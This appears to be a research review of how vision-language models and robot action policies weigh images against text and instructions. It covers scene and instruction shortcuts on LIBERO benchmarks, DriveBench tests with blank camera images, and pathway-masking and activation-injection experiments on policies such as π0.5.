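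Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, found a similar turning point by comparing a model's internal states with and without the image. From a certain layer on, the difference grew much faster for questions that required the image. In Gemma-3 models of three sizes, this layer was about 60% of the way through the network. They suggest that before this layer, the network has registered the image but does not yet use it for the task. Average attention to the image predicted whether answers were correct only weakly and inconsistently.

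Vankadaru and DuTell then identified the 20 attention heads that contribute most to the image's answer. In seven of eight architectures, replacing the output of these heads with its average reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Tripling the heads' effect restored the image's answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed its expectation. On another set of pictures, this worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models. Removing the image's influence is therefore much easier than restoring it. Visual evidence takes the same route when the image agrees with the expectation, so prior override seems to arise from the ordinary process of reading an image, not from a separate mechanism for conflicts.

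Models also make the opposite mistake, following the image when the question calls for memory. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues gave five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time with normal pictures but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones, because they often reported the colour in the picture. Disabling 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads switched 68% to 96% of the correct answers from the remembered colour to the one in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of answers to questions about the picture itself.

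Both results can be true because the two studies disabled different heads. Vankadaru and DuTell chose heads that carry the image's answer, while Lietzow and colleagues chose heads on which the remembered answer depends. The results still give different impressions of what a VLM does by default, and the prompts probably explain part of the difference. A question about what is usual calls for an answer from memory, yet the models often described the picture anyway, so it would be wrong to say that VLMs generally rely on memory over images.

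### Text-heavy training

Deng and colleagues attribute text dominance to the large share of plain text in a VLM's training. With N text-only examples and M examples that include images, their upper bounds on a model's error contain these terms:

- **text only:** M / (N + M) · ε
- **text with images:** N / (N + M) · ε

Here ε reflects the mismatch between the two kinds of data. If 99 of every 100 examples are plain text, the term is 0.01ε for text and 0.99ε for text with images. But a model's error can be lower than its upper bound, and a model that makes more errors on images does not necessarily follow the text when the text and image conflict.

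Many of the expectations may also come from text. According to *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), language models trained only on text acquire extensive knowledge of the visual world, which makes them easier to adapt to images. That knowledge could also let a model answer a question about bananas before it has processed a picture of one.

Models that start with mostly text training can still differ in whether they follow the text or the image. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models on 2,000 cases where the text and image conflicted but each was easy to read on its own. Most models preferred the text, and LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in only 13% of the cases where it chose one or the other. But Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the image, although they share the same basic design of an image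 encoder, a connecting layer and a language model.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models against their original preferences. The preferences shifted further when the training data contained more conflicts, and Qwen2.5-VL's shifted further at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Deng and colleagues found that leaving text-only examples out of their fine-tuning data, while keeping the total the same, could make the model overcorrect and reject text even when it was helpful.

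These experiments show that training data can change the preference, but they alter only the last stage of training. Testing the imbalance explanation directly would require training otherwise similar models from scratch with different proportions of text and images.

### Failing to see and seeing but not using

When a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to encode the blue, or it may have encoded it correctly and answered "yellow" anyway. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations in ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

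One study compared each model's internal state for a blue banana with its state for a yellow one. If wrong answers came from a failure to register the colour, the two states should be more alike when the model wrongly calls the blue banana yellow. But the average difference was about the same size whether the model answered correctly or not, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states also identified the colour about equally well in both cases. How strongly the colour was encoded predicted individual answers barely better than chance (0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5).

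Across seven models, the gap between the final-layer scores for the pictured answer and the usual answer did predict success, with a correlation of 0.85. This is partly expected, because those scores largely determine the answer. In a stronger test, replacing the internal states for a blue banana with those for a yellow one partway through the network switched 60% to 84% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. So the encoded colour influences the answer when the model follows the image. Shifting the internal states towards the image's answer improved accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points.

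These pictures were clear, and the odd colour was hard to miss. When an object is small or blurred, a model may well lose the visual evidence itself, which would explain why restoring a blurred object helped and sharpening a clear one did not. When Pan and colleagues blurred images, accuracy from the image alone fell gradually, but answers shifted sharply towards the text where it conflicted with the image. A blurred image can therefore still contain enough to answer the question, but too little to outweigh a contradictory sentence.

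When a robot reaches for another can instead of the soup, its network may have failed to encode the soup, or it may have encoded the soup correctly but sent the arm elsewhere. A better camera could help in the first case but probably not in the second.

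## Do robot policies inherit the preference for text?

For the most part they don't. When researchers give a fine-tuned VLA a new instruction and leave the table as it was, the arm usually does the task it practised in that scene. Such a policy has learned a scene shortcut: it does whatever the scene was paired with in training, regardless of the instruction. (Some papers call this a vision shortcut.)

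Evidence of a preference for text is strongest for policies fine-tuned on LIBERO and more mixed for generalist policies. Many VLMs that answer questions about driving keep answering when the camera shows nothing, which is a different problem.

### Removing the instruction

Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO by 16 points, while moving the camera lowered it by 37. The smaller drop could mean either that the policy understood the new wordings or that it made little use of any wording, so Fei and colleagues tried blank instructions. Its results in the Object suite hardly changed, which pointed to the second explanation.

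Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, compared three policies with and without instructions. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Policy | With instruction, average | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long | Without: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
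| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one starting scene, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored almost exactly 10%, the rate expected by chance. They probably completed some familiar task nearly every time, but usually not the one being scored. By the same arithmetic, π0's 3.4% means it completed one of the ten tasks in only about a third of episodes.

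With instructions, all three policies succeed in at least 95% of Goal episodes. So they use the words, at least when the tasks can't be told apart from the image.

Fei and colleagues report a different pattern for OpenVLA-OFT, with a clear drop only in the Long suite, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. In Fang and colleagues' test, the same model lost 88 points in Goal and less than 10 in Long. Their result is easier to believe because Grant and colleagues also saw success collapse in Goal. The Fei and Fang groups may have used different versions of the model. Fang and colleagues used one trained on all four suites together, which Fei and colleagues list as a separate variant.

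A policy that has always received a written instruction may fail on a blank one because the input is unfamiliar, so π0's low average doesn't prove that it follows instructions better than the other policies. To test that, the experimenter has to give π0 a normal instruction for a different task.

### Changing the instruction: LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF for this purpose. It keeps LIBERO's layouts and assigns counterfactual instructions, which are feasible requests for a task other than the one trained in that scene. There are 50 tasks in four suites:

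- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the trained one.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) has several stages and involves new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. The letters stand for "out of distribution".

The benchmark reports both a success rate and a grounding rate, which is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object the instruction names. A policy may pick up the right object and then drop it, which lowers success but not grounding. Grounding therefore better measures whether the words had an effect, although it can presumably count an accidental touch. Fang and colleagues call behaviour faithful if it follows the instruction and biased if it follows the original training task, and they compute success and grounding rates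 for both kinds of behaviour.

They ran every task 50 times with policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, including X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters. These are the averages over the four suites, in percent:

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the trained object | Completed the requested task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
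| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

On average, every policy completed the trained task far more often than the requested one, but results varied widely between suites. π0 touched the requested object in 71% of CF-Spatial episodes and 6% of CF-Object episodes. X-VLA completed 48% of the requested tasks and 9% of the trained ones in CF-Long, but none of the requested tasks in CF-Object. A policy can therefore follow a changed instruction in one kind of scene but not in another.

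π0 also shows how misleading a blank instruction can be. Without words, it completed 16% of tasks in LIBERO's Long suite. With a counterfactual instruction in CF-Long, it completed the *original* task 63% of the time. Apparently π0 needs some sentence in order to work properly, but the sentence doesn't have to name the task. Judging by the blank test alone, one would have thought π0 much less prone to the scene shortcut than it is.

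Fang and colleagues describe the conflict between scene and instruction with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

Here a is the movement, o the camera images and l the instruction. The first factor is how likely each movement is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that movement. Suppose the scene alone makes reaching for the soup 98% likely and reaching for the sauce 2% likely, and that "pick up the tomato sauce" fits reaching for the sauce 20 times better than reaching for the soup. The odds of reaching for the sauce are then 0.02 × 20 to 0.98, a probability of about 29%. The instruction would have to fit reaching for the sauce more than 49 times better before the arm was more likely to go there. The formula is a way of thinking about the policy, and nobody has shown that the network computes these two factors separately.

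One way to weaken the scene's influence without changing the instructions is to remove the familiar object, the one used in the trained task. Fang and colleagues did this in the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same counterfactual instructions. Average grounding for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. For π0.5 alone, grounding rose from 39% to 69%. In many of the earlier failures, then, the policy could find the requested object but went to the familiar one instead. This doesn't explain every failure, because OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object in only 32% of episodes after the familiar one was removed. Removing an object also leaves the gripper fewer wrong things to touch, which could account for a little of the improvement.

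Maps of where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials show a similar pattern. The grasps cluster tightly around the trained object with the trained instruction, and still centre on it with no instruction. A counterfactual instruction spreads them over both objects, so it makes the policy more likely to grasp the requested object but does not ensure that it will.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found a similar collapse with their own set of instructions. A LIBERO-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on 59 new tasks set in the same layouts. It succeeded in 29.3% of episodes when the instruction named a different object to pick up (0% to 80% on individual tasks) and 11.0% when the instruction identified another copy of the same object by its position. When the instruction named a different destination, the policy failed in all 260 episodes.

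Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 neglects the destination more than any other part of the instruction. That may be right, but they gave credit only for completed tasks, and a policy can head for the right place and still fail to put the object down there. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, π0.5 had learned to stack cups and was asked to put a cup in a basket. It headed for the basket in all ten trials but succeeded in only two.

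The scene shortcut also appears in policies outside these two studies. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports similar failures in GR00T N1.7 and in world-action models, a related kind of policy.

### Real robots and generalist policies

LIBERO is close to a worst case because, outside the Goal suite, a policy is trained on a single task in each layout until it almost never fails. A robot in someone's kitchen might have learned from more varied recordings, which would make the task harder to infer from the scene.

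Fang and colleagues' real-robot experiments are only a small step in that direction. They fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, a single demonstration of each alternative, and none for objects it was meant to meet for the first time. Each request got ten trials. These are some of the counterfactual requests, with the number of trials in which the arm went for each target:

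| Request | Trained target | Requested target | Trained target chosen | Another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprite | Coke | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fanta | Coke | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mustard | tape | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pringles | tape | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Left cup | middle cup | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Right cup | middle cup | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Rubik's Cube (new object) | cup | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Basketball (new object) | cup | 7 | 3 | 0 |

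Ten trials give only rough figures, but the rows differ clearly. π0.5 nearly always distinguished the cans by name, but when the cups looked identical and only "left" or "right" distinguished them, it took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. In three of the four errors with the Rubik's Cube, the policy chose the basketball, which also had no demonstrations, so not every wrong choice is a scene shortcut.

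The shortcut can also make a policy do more than the user asked. After training on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", π0.5 received only the first half of the sentence. It also put the banana on the tray in eight of ten trials.

*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) tested π0.5, a generalist policy, on a real arm without tuning it on any demonstrations from the test scene. The policy reached for the requested object in 80% of trials with red and green cubes and 70% with novel objects. It grasped none of them, probably because the gripper and camera position differed from those in its training data. On LIBERO, by contrast, policies are very good at moving objects but often move the wrong one. The 80% is less impressive if the two cubes were the only choices, since a random reach would be right half the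 time. Still, π0.5 seems to have some ability to choose an object by name before tuning, and tuning on narrow data can make that ability harder to see.

Other evidence on generalists is less encouraging. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms in many places. Without further tuning, the policy often took the nearest object or a wrong one. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), a real robot running π0.5 often stayed still if another object was already in the container, perhaps because the scene looked like a finished task. In both cases the image seems to have influenced the policy more than the instruction did, and this could happen even if the policy had not memorised a particular table.

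Simulation allows larger tests. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested DROID-trained policies on 120 simulated household tasks that they had not been tuned for. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes with the default instructions and 15.3% with vaguer ones. A policy that ignored the instructions would have done equally well with both. Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a weakness, since a policy that understood the task should cope with either wording. That expectation is reasonable, but stable performance can also mean that a policy makes little use of its instructions. This is probably why OpenVLA-OFT copes rather well with rewording on LIBERO.

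RoboLab did not separately test blank or counterfactual instructions, so its results don't show how often the scene overrides a clear request. Another simulated benchmark, *MESA* (2026), tested DROID-trained policies without tuning, but they completed fewer than 2% of subtasks, too few to support a conclusion.

*π0.7* (2026) tests directly for the shortcut in a generalist policy. In the training data, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so Physical Intelligence asked the robot to do the opposite and put the dishes in the bin. A second task reversed a routine in which the robot had always moved food from the fridge to the microwave. The company's earlier models, including π0.5, struggled with both tasks, so broad training had not removed the shortcut where the data always paired a scene with one behaviour.

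π0.7 did much better without any tuning for the tasks. In the fridge task, however, it depended on subgoal images, which a separate model generates from the instruction. These are a developer's tests of its own model, and they cover two reversals, but they do suggest that the scene shortcut is something better training and richer inputs can reduce.

### Driving models without a camera

A planner that answers in words is closer to an ordinary VLM than to a VLA, so it might keep the VLM's preference for text. Most experiments that withhold or degrade the camera images come from driving, where a VLM answers questions such as whether the car ahead is turning or what the driver should do next.

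*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark DriveBench and tested 12 VLMs with clear images, 15 kinds of damaged images, and completely black ones. The results below show the accuracy of seven models on multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clear images | Black images |
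|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without a view of the road. People scored 93% with the clear images, so the models were getting little from the pictures even when they were clear. The questions helped the models guess, because each one named a camera and the object's position in its image. Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to black images varied with that position. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" under every kind of image damage. Xie and colleagues drew their questions from a dataset in which 78.6% of the answers about the car's own future movement were "going straight". They rebalanced the options, but a model may have learned the same bias elsewhere.

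The last two models in the table scored below chance on black images. Perhaps they sometimes gave no choice, which counts as an error but would be the right response to a black screen. Many models seem able to detect a damaged image if the question mentions the damage. When it did, for example by calling the scene a snowy day, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and some answers now stated that the image did not allow a judgement.

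GPT-4o's open-ended planning advice scored almost as well with black images as with clear ones, averaging 73.2 and 75.8 out of 100 when graded by another language model. Some advice, such as "keep a safe distance", is sensible on almost any road, so a planner that can't see the scene can still write plausible instructions that have no basis in it. A robot controller that can't see fails visibly because it has no equivalent action that suits almost any scene.

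DriveBench did not pair a clear image with a false sentence, so its finding is weaker than text dominance. It shows that some VLMs fill in missing visual evidence from general knowledge and hints in the question. When the view is good, these models might still rely on the camera image over a false report.

The models in DriveBench are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked each question twice, once with all the images needed to answer it and once with some of that evidence missing. For example, the second version might show a car but leave out the earlier frames that show whether it is moving. The models could abstain, which was the correct response to the second version.

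Without special training, five models still answered in 30% (Gemma-4-12B) to 71% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) of those cases. Qwen3-VL-8B was right about motion 83% of the time when it had the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only 1% of the motion questions. It was fairly good at locating the vehicles in question, so it failed because it judged their movement from images that could not show movement, not because it overlooked them.

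Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the unsupported answers. After training on about 13,000 pairs of this kind, Gemma-4-12B answered without sufficient evidence in 0.4% of cases, down from 30%, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.7%, down from 51%. Both also became more accurate when the evidence was present. Nguyen and colleagues used different driving scenes for training and testing but removed evidence in the same ways, so a model may have learned to recognize questions with missing images. A camera failure unlike any in training would be a harder test of whether the model withholds an answer.

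## What does an instruction select in a robot policy?

Some policies nearly ignore language and do the familiar task whatever the user types. In others, the instruction does change where the arm goes, but the arm goes to where the named object was in training, even if the object is now somewhere else. This second pattern is the instruction shortcut. An onlooker could easily confuse it with the scene shortcut, because in both cases the gripper tends to close on the wrong thing.

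### Moving the object or changing the request

LIBERO-PRO modifies the LIBERO benchmark to test whether policies have memorised their tasks. Its Position change swaps the positions of the requested object and another object on the table but keeps the instruction. Its Task change leaves the table as it was and changes the request. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both changes to test what determines where the arm goes in six policies.

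Suppose the soup has swapped places with another grocery item and the user asks for the soup as usual. A policy that finds the can in the image will go to its new position. If the arm goes to the old position, either shortcut could be responsible, because in training this scene's task always led there and the soup stood there.

The Task change can tell the shortcuts apart. If the soup stays put and the user asks for the cream cheese, the arm has three places to go:

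- **the soup**, if the policy follows the scene;
- **the cream cheese's training place**, where some other item now stands, if the policy recalls a place from the instruction;
- **the cream cheese itself**, if the policy finds it in the image.

This works only when the three places differ. The ten target objects in LIBERO's Object suite occupy only two places in training, so Zhang and colleagues picked five scenes and requests for which the three places are different. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted this as a reach if it closed on the requested object. The table shows where the gripper closed after the request changed, as a share of 100 or 200 episodes. TurboVLA is a small policy built for speed, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as compressed tokens.

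| Policy | Original task's object | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

Almost none of the policies got the requested object, but they failed in different ways. The new request had essentially no effect on OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA. It usually determined where the three π models moved the arm, but they didn't move it to the object.

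The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA used for this test were fine-tuned only on the Object suite, where the image alone reveals the task, so training hardly required them to learn the words. This is probably only part of the explanation. When the user asks for the soup in the cream cheese scene, the soup apparently stands at its own training position, so a policy that only recalled that position would still reach it. π0 reached the soup in all 50 episodes, while a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites never did.

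When the object moved but the instruction stayed the same, five of the policies closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

### How far the object has moved

These swaps moved the object by about 18 cm or more. With smaller distances the results look much better, at least for the π models. Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, some cream cheese and a wine bottle in LIBERO's Goal suite to six new positions each and left the training places empty. These are the shares of episodes with a reach:

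| Distance moved | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 5% | 42.5% | 80% | 100% |
| 20–30 cm | 2.5% | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| Over 30 cm | 0% | 0% | 3% | 24% |

The first two rows are each based on only four positions. In a larger test with ten groceries, π0.5's reaches fell even more steeply, from 179 reaches in 200 episodes under 20 cm to 16 in 143 at 20–30 cm and none in 246 beyond 30 cm.

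A policy with the instruction shortcut therefore still responds to where objects are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the arm towards a familiar place, and that vision then adjusts the last part of the movement. In π0.5, the movement tokens attend less to the requested object the farther the gripper is from it, especially through the wrist camera. If the suggestion is right, vision would correct for an object moved 10 cm from its old place but not for one moved 40 cm. This is a plausible explanation of the results, though attention alone can't confirm it.

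It also means that a small nudge is a poor test for the instruction shortcut, because a policy could pass it while still aiming at a remembered place.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reaches a moved object where π0 never does, which suggests that it can still locate a named object in the image. Attention points the same way. When the wine bottle moved, the share of attention that the tokens for its name gave to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, the name's attention to the right object was 6.4 times its average over the image in π0.5, and between 0.8 and 1.5 times in the four other policies measured. The arm nevertheless went mostly to the old place, hence the title *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

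The policy might have located the object but not used its location, or used the location but given more weight to something else. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. In π0.5, information from the words can reach the movement tokens through the image tokens, which the researchers call the grounding pathway, or without passing through the image tokens, which is the direct pathway. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer closes one pathway and leaves the other open.

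They ran 200 episodes per condition with the requested object moved:

| Pathway masked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The count of 29 is lower than the earlier 42 mainly because it leaves out two tasks in which the moved object landed on the suite's other training place, where a reach could be recall. Completed tasks include those two, which is why 81 can exceed 64.)

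Masking the grounding pathway eliminated every reach, so locating the object did affect the policy's actions. Masking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches, so on balance an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup" had been steering the arm away from the named object through that pathway. In π0, masking either pathway produced no reaches, which is consistent with its weak attention to named objects.

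The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because the gripper still closed at the training place in 86 episodes with both pathways masked. The instruction can't affect the movements in that condition, so the scene must have triggered those closures. π0.5 seems to have both shortcuts, and the direct pathway only partly explains why it goes to the training place.

Better evidence that the direct pathway carries a remembered place comes from a test in which the image tokens and the movement tokens attended to different instructions. In the orange juice task, when the movement tokens attended to a second object's instruction, 16 of 50 first gripper closes were at that object's training place. None were there when the movement tokens attended to the orange juice instruction or to no instruction. In the soup task, 29 of 50 were at the soup's training place when the movement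 tokens attended to the soup instruction, compared with 9 when they attended to another instruction or none. The test covers only these two tasks, and in each, only one of the two instructions clearly drew the gripper to its object's training place.

Hiding only the slots for the object's name from the movement tokens left the number of reaches at 30, so the name doesn't have its effect through those slots. Instructions in this suite differ only in the name, so the slots for other words, such as "basket", must already contain information about which object the sentence is about.

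These effects do not appear in familiar scenes. With the objects at their training places, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway masked. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the direct pathway nearly dispensable there, but that holds only for short tasks. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, had earlier masked the same pathway in π0.5. Success stayed within two percentage points of normal in the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, but fell from 93.5% to 39.0% in Long. Perhaps the words help the policy keep track of which stage comes next.

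Their results also give a reason to be careful with masking. In the Long suite, blocking the exchange between words and image reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct pathway as well raised it to 71.5%. Removing more of the instruction should not help, so a mask probably does more than remove information. It can also put the network in a state that did not occur in training.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance, strengthens one pathway and suppresses the other while the robot runs. It doesn't work for every object. For example, the name "BBQ sauce" draws no more attention to the BBQ sauce than other objects' names do, and neither correction helped with that bottle.

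### Asking for another object on the table

*Encoded but Not in Control* studies the same question in a different set of policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In each of the Object suite's ten scenes, the researchers kept the table fixed and requested each of the five other groceries in turn. They repeated this on a real robot with six layouts of the same six objects. They counted an episode as going for an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it.

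| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

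The real robot did no better than the simulated one. Learning to predict future images didn't help either, although the predictions might have shown that the robot was about to pick up the wrong thing.

The researchers then tested whether the network had lost the new request. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to identify the requested object from the average of the internal vectors in the instruction's slots. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes were right almost every time, before and after fine-tuning, in simulation and on the real robot. The network still encoded the requested object even when the arm reached for a different one.

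That rules out only a weak explanation. The probes read the slots where the word "milk" went in, and it would be surprising if no trace of it remained there. They don't show that the policy had linked the word to the carton, and the researchers say that a successful probe doesn't establish that the policy uses the information or has found the object. The more telling result may be that probes could also identify the *scene* from the instruction's slots. Within a scene, that information can only have come from the image, so the words' vectors had come to carry some information about the table.

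Changing the instruction affected what the policies did. A random sentence such as "find the rusty lamp and bring it to the volcano" cut π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% in Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% in Goal. Replacing only the nouns with random ones had a much smaller effect, with success at 96.6% in Object and 81.5% in Goal. This is weak evidence that the policy ignores nouns, because the replacement list leaves out many of the nouns that matter. It has "basket" and "bowl" but not "soup", "milk", "ketchup" or "stove", so "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" would lose only "basket". Most of the Goal instructions would also still differ from one another after the swap, so a policy that treats each sentence as a label could still tell them apart.

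As an example of poor grounding, the paper shows an episode in which the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce but π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that, in π0.5, attention from a name follows the requested object. After a changed request, they measured that attention at 4.5 times the image average on the requested object and 1.0 times at the original task's location. The example may be unrepresentative, since BBQ sauce is the object they found π0.5 could not locate by name.

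### Do the two studies disagree about π0.5?

π0.5 rarely reaches the object it is asked for. Across LIBERO-PRO's full set of ten changed requests for the Object suite, Zhang and colleagues found that it did so in 13.0% of episodes, the same figure as in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Even this overstates how well it finds objects, because ten of the 13 percentage points come from requests for the soup in the cream cheese scene. π0 also reached the soup there every time, apparently because the can was standing where the policy remembered it.

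The two studies disagree about where the arm goes instead. In one, it goes to the original object 86.5% of the time, which looks like a scene shortcut. In the other, it goes to the original object only 18% of the time, and mostly goes to where the new object was during training.

The suite's use of two training positions could explain why these figures differ. If the soup and the milk occupied the same position in training, a policy that is asked for milk in the soup scene and goes to where the milk used to be will reach the soup. An observer would record this as a scene shortcut, even though the instruction determined where the policy went. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, but the other study did not.

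Neither paper estimates how much this explains, but their supplements contain enough data to do so. The distances that Zhang and colleagues report imply that five of the ten objects (soup, ketchup, butter, milk and chocolate pudding) share one place and the other five (cream cheese, salad dressing, BBQ sauce, tomato sauce and orange juice) share another. Given the list of objects in each scene, exactly two of the five alternative requests in every scene are therefore for objects that share the original object's place. A policy that only recalled places would go to the original object in 40% of trials. If π0.5 also followed the scene 18% of the time when the places differ, the figure would rise to about half.

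That is still far below 86.5%. The shared places are a confound, but on this estimate they explain only part of the gap.

Different scoring probably doesn't explain the rest. A committed approach is a looser criterion than the first close of the gripper, but π0.5 also completed the original task in 69.5% of trials, and completion leaves little room for interpretation. Approaches to the requested and original objects add up to 99.5%, so the arm almost never went for a third object, whereas pure recall would often require it to.

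The two groups may have run different fine-tuned versions of π0.5, or the same one with different settings. Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released LIBERO version. The other group reports only that they used a version fine-tuned on all of LIBERO and built on the same public code. Running one version on both sets of requests would settle the question. Until then, it seems safest to say that π0.5 has both shortcuts and that their relative strength is uncertain. The 86 episodes in which it went to the old place with no instruction also support this view.

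### Replaying one task in another scene

To find out what a policy's activations (the vectors inside the network) represent, Grant and colleagues recorded them while the policy successfully did task A. They then put the robot in scene B, gave it instruction B, and at every step overwrote the activations at chosen layers with those from A. They call this activation injection. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should reach for the cup in the new scene. If they represented a path through space, the arm should repeat the path from task A.

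To score an episode, they compared the movements under injection (a) with those recorded for each task (a_A and a_B):

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a movement scores 0.9 against A and 0.4 against B, Δ is 0.5, so the movement matches A, the injected task, more closely. The override rate is the share of movements that match A more closely than B, excluding near-ties where Δ is within 0.05 of zero.

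In π0.5, the override rate was 99.6% over 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of them. The rate was also high in X-VLA (99.8%) and OpenVLA-OFT (96.4%), but only 57.0% in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA. The X-VLA figure is inflated because 60% of its steps were near-ties. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a coordinate-bound motor program, a path tied to fixed positions in the workspace rather than to objects.

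The 99.6% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the π0.5 experiment overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers in every movement slot. Almost nothing comes after those layers except the conversion into movements. By that point, any policy must already have settled on its movements, even one that found the object by looking carefully. Overwriting the layers would therefore produce a replay whether or not the policy had looked. The experiment shows that the late layers contain a path, but not how the policy chose it.

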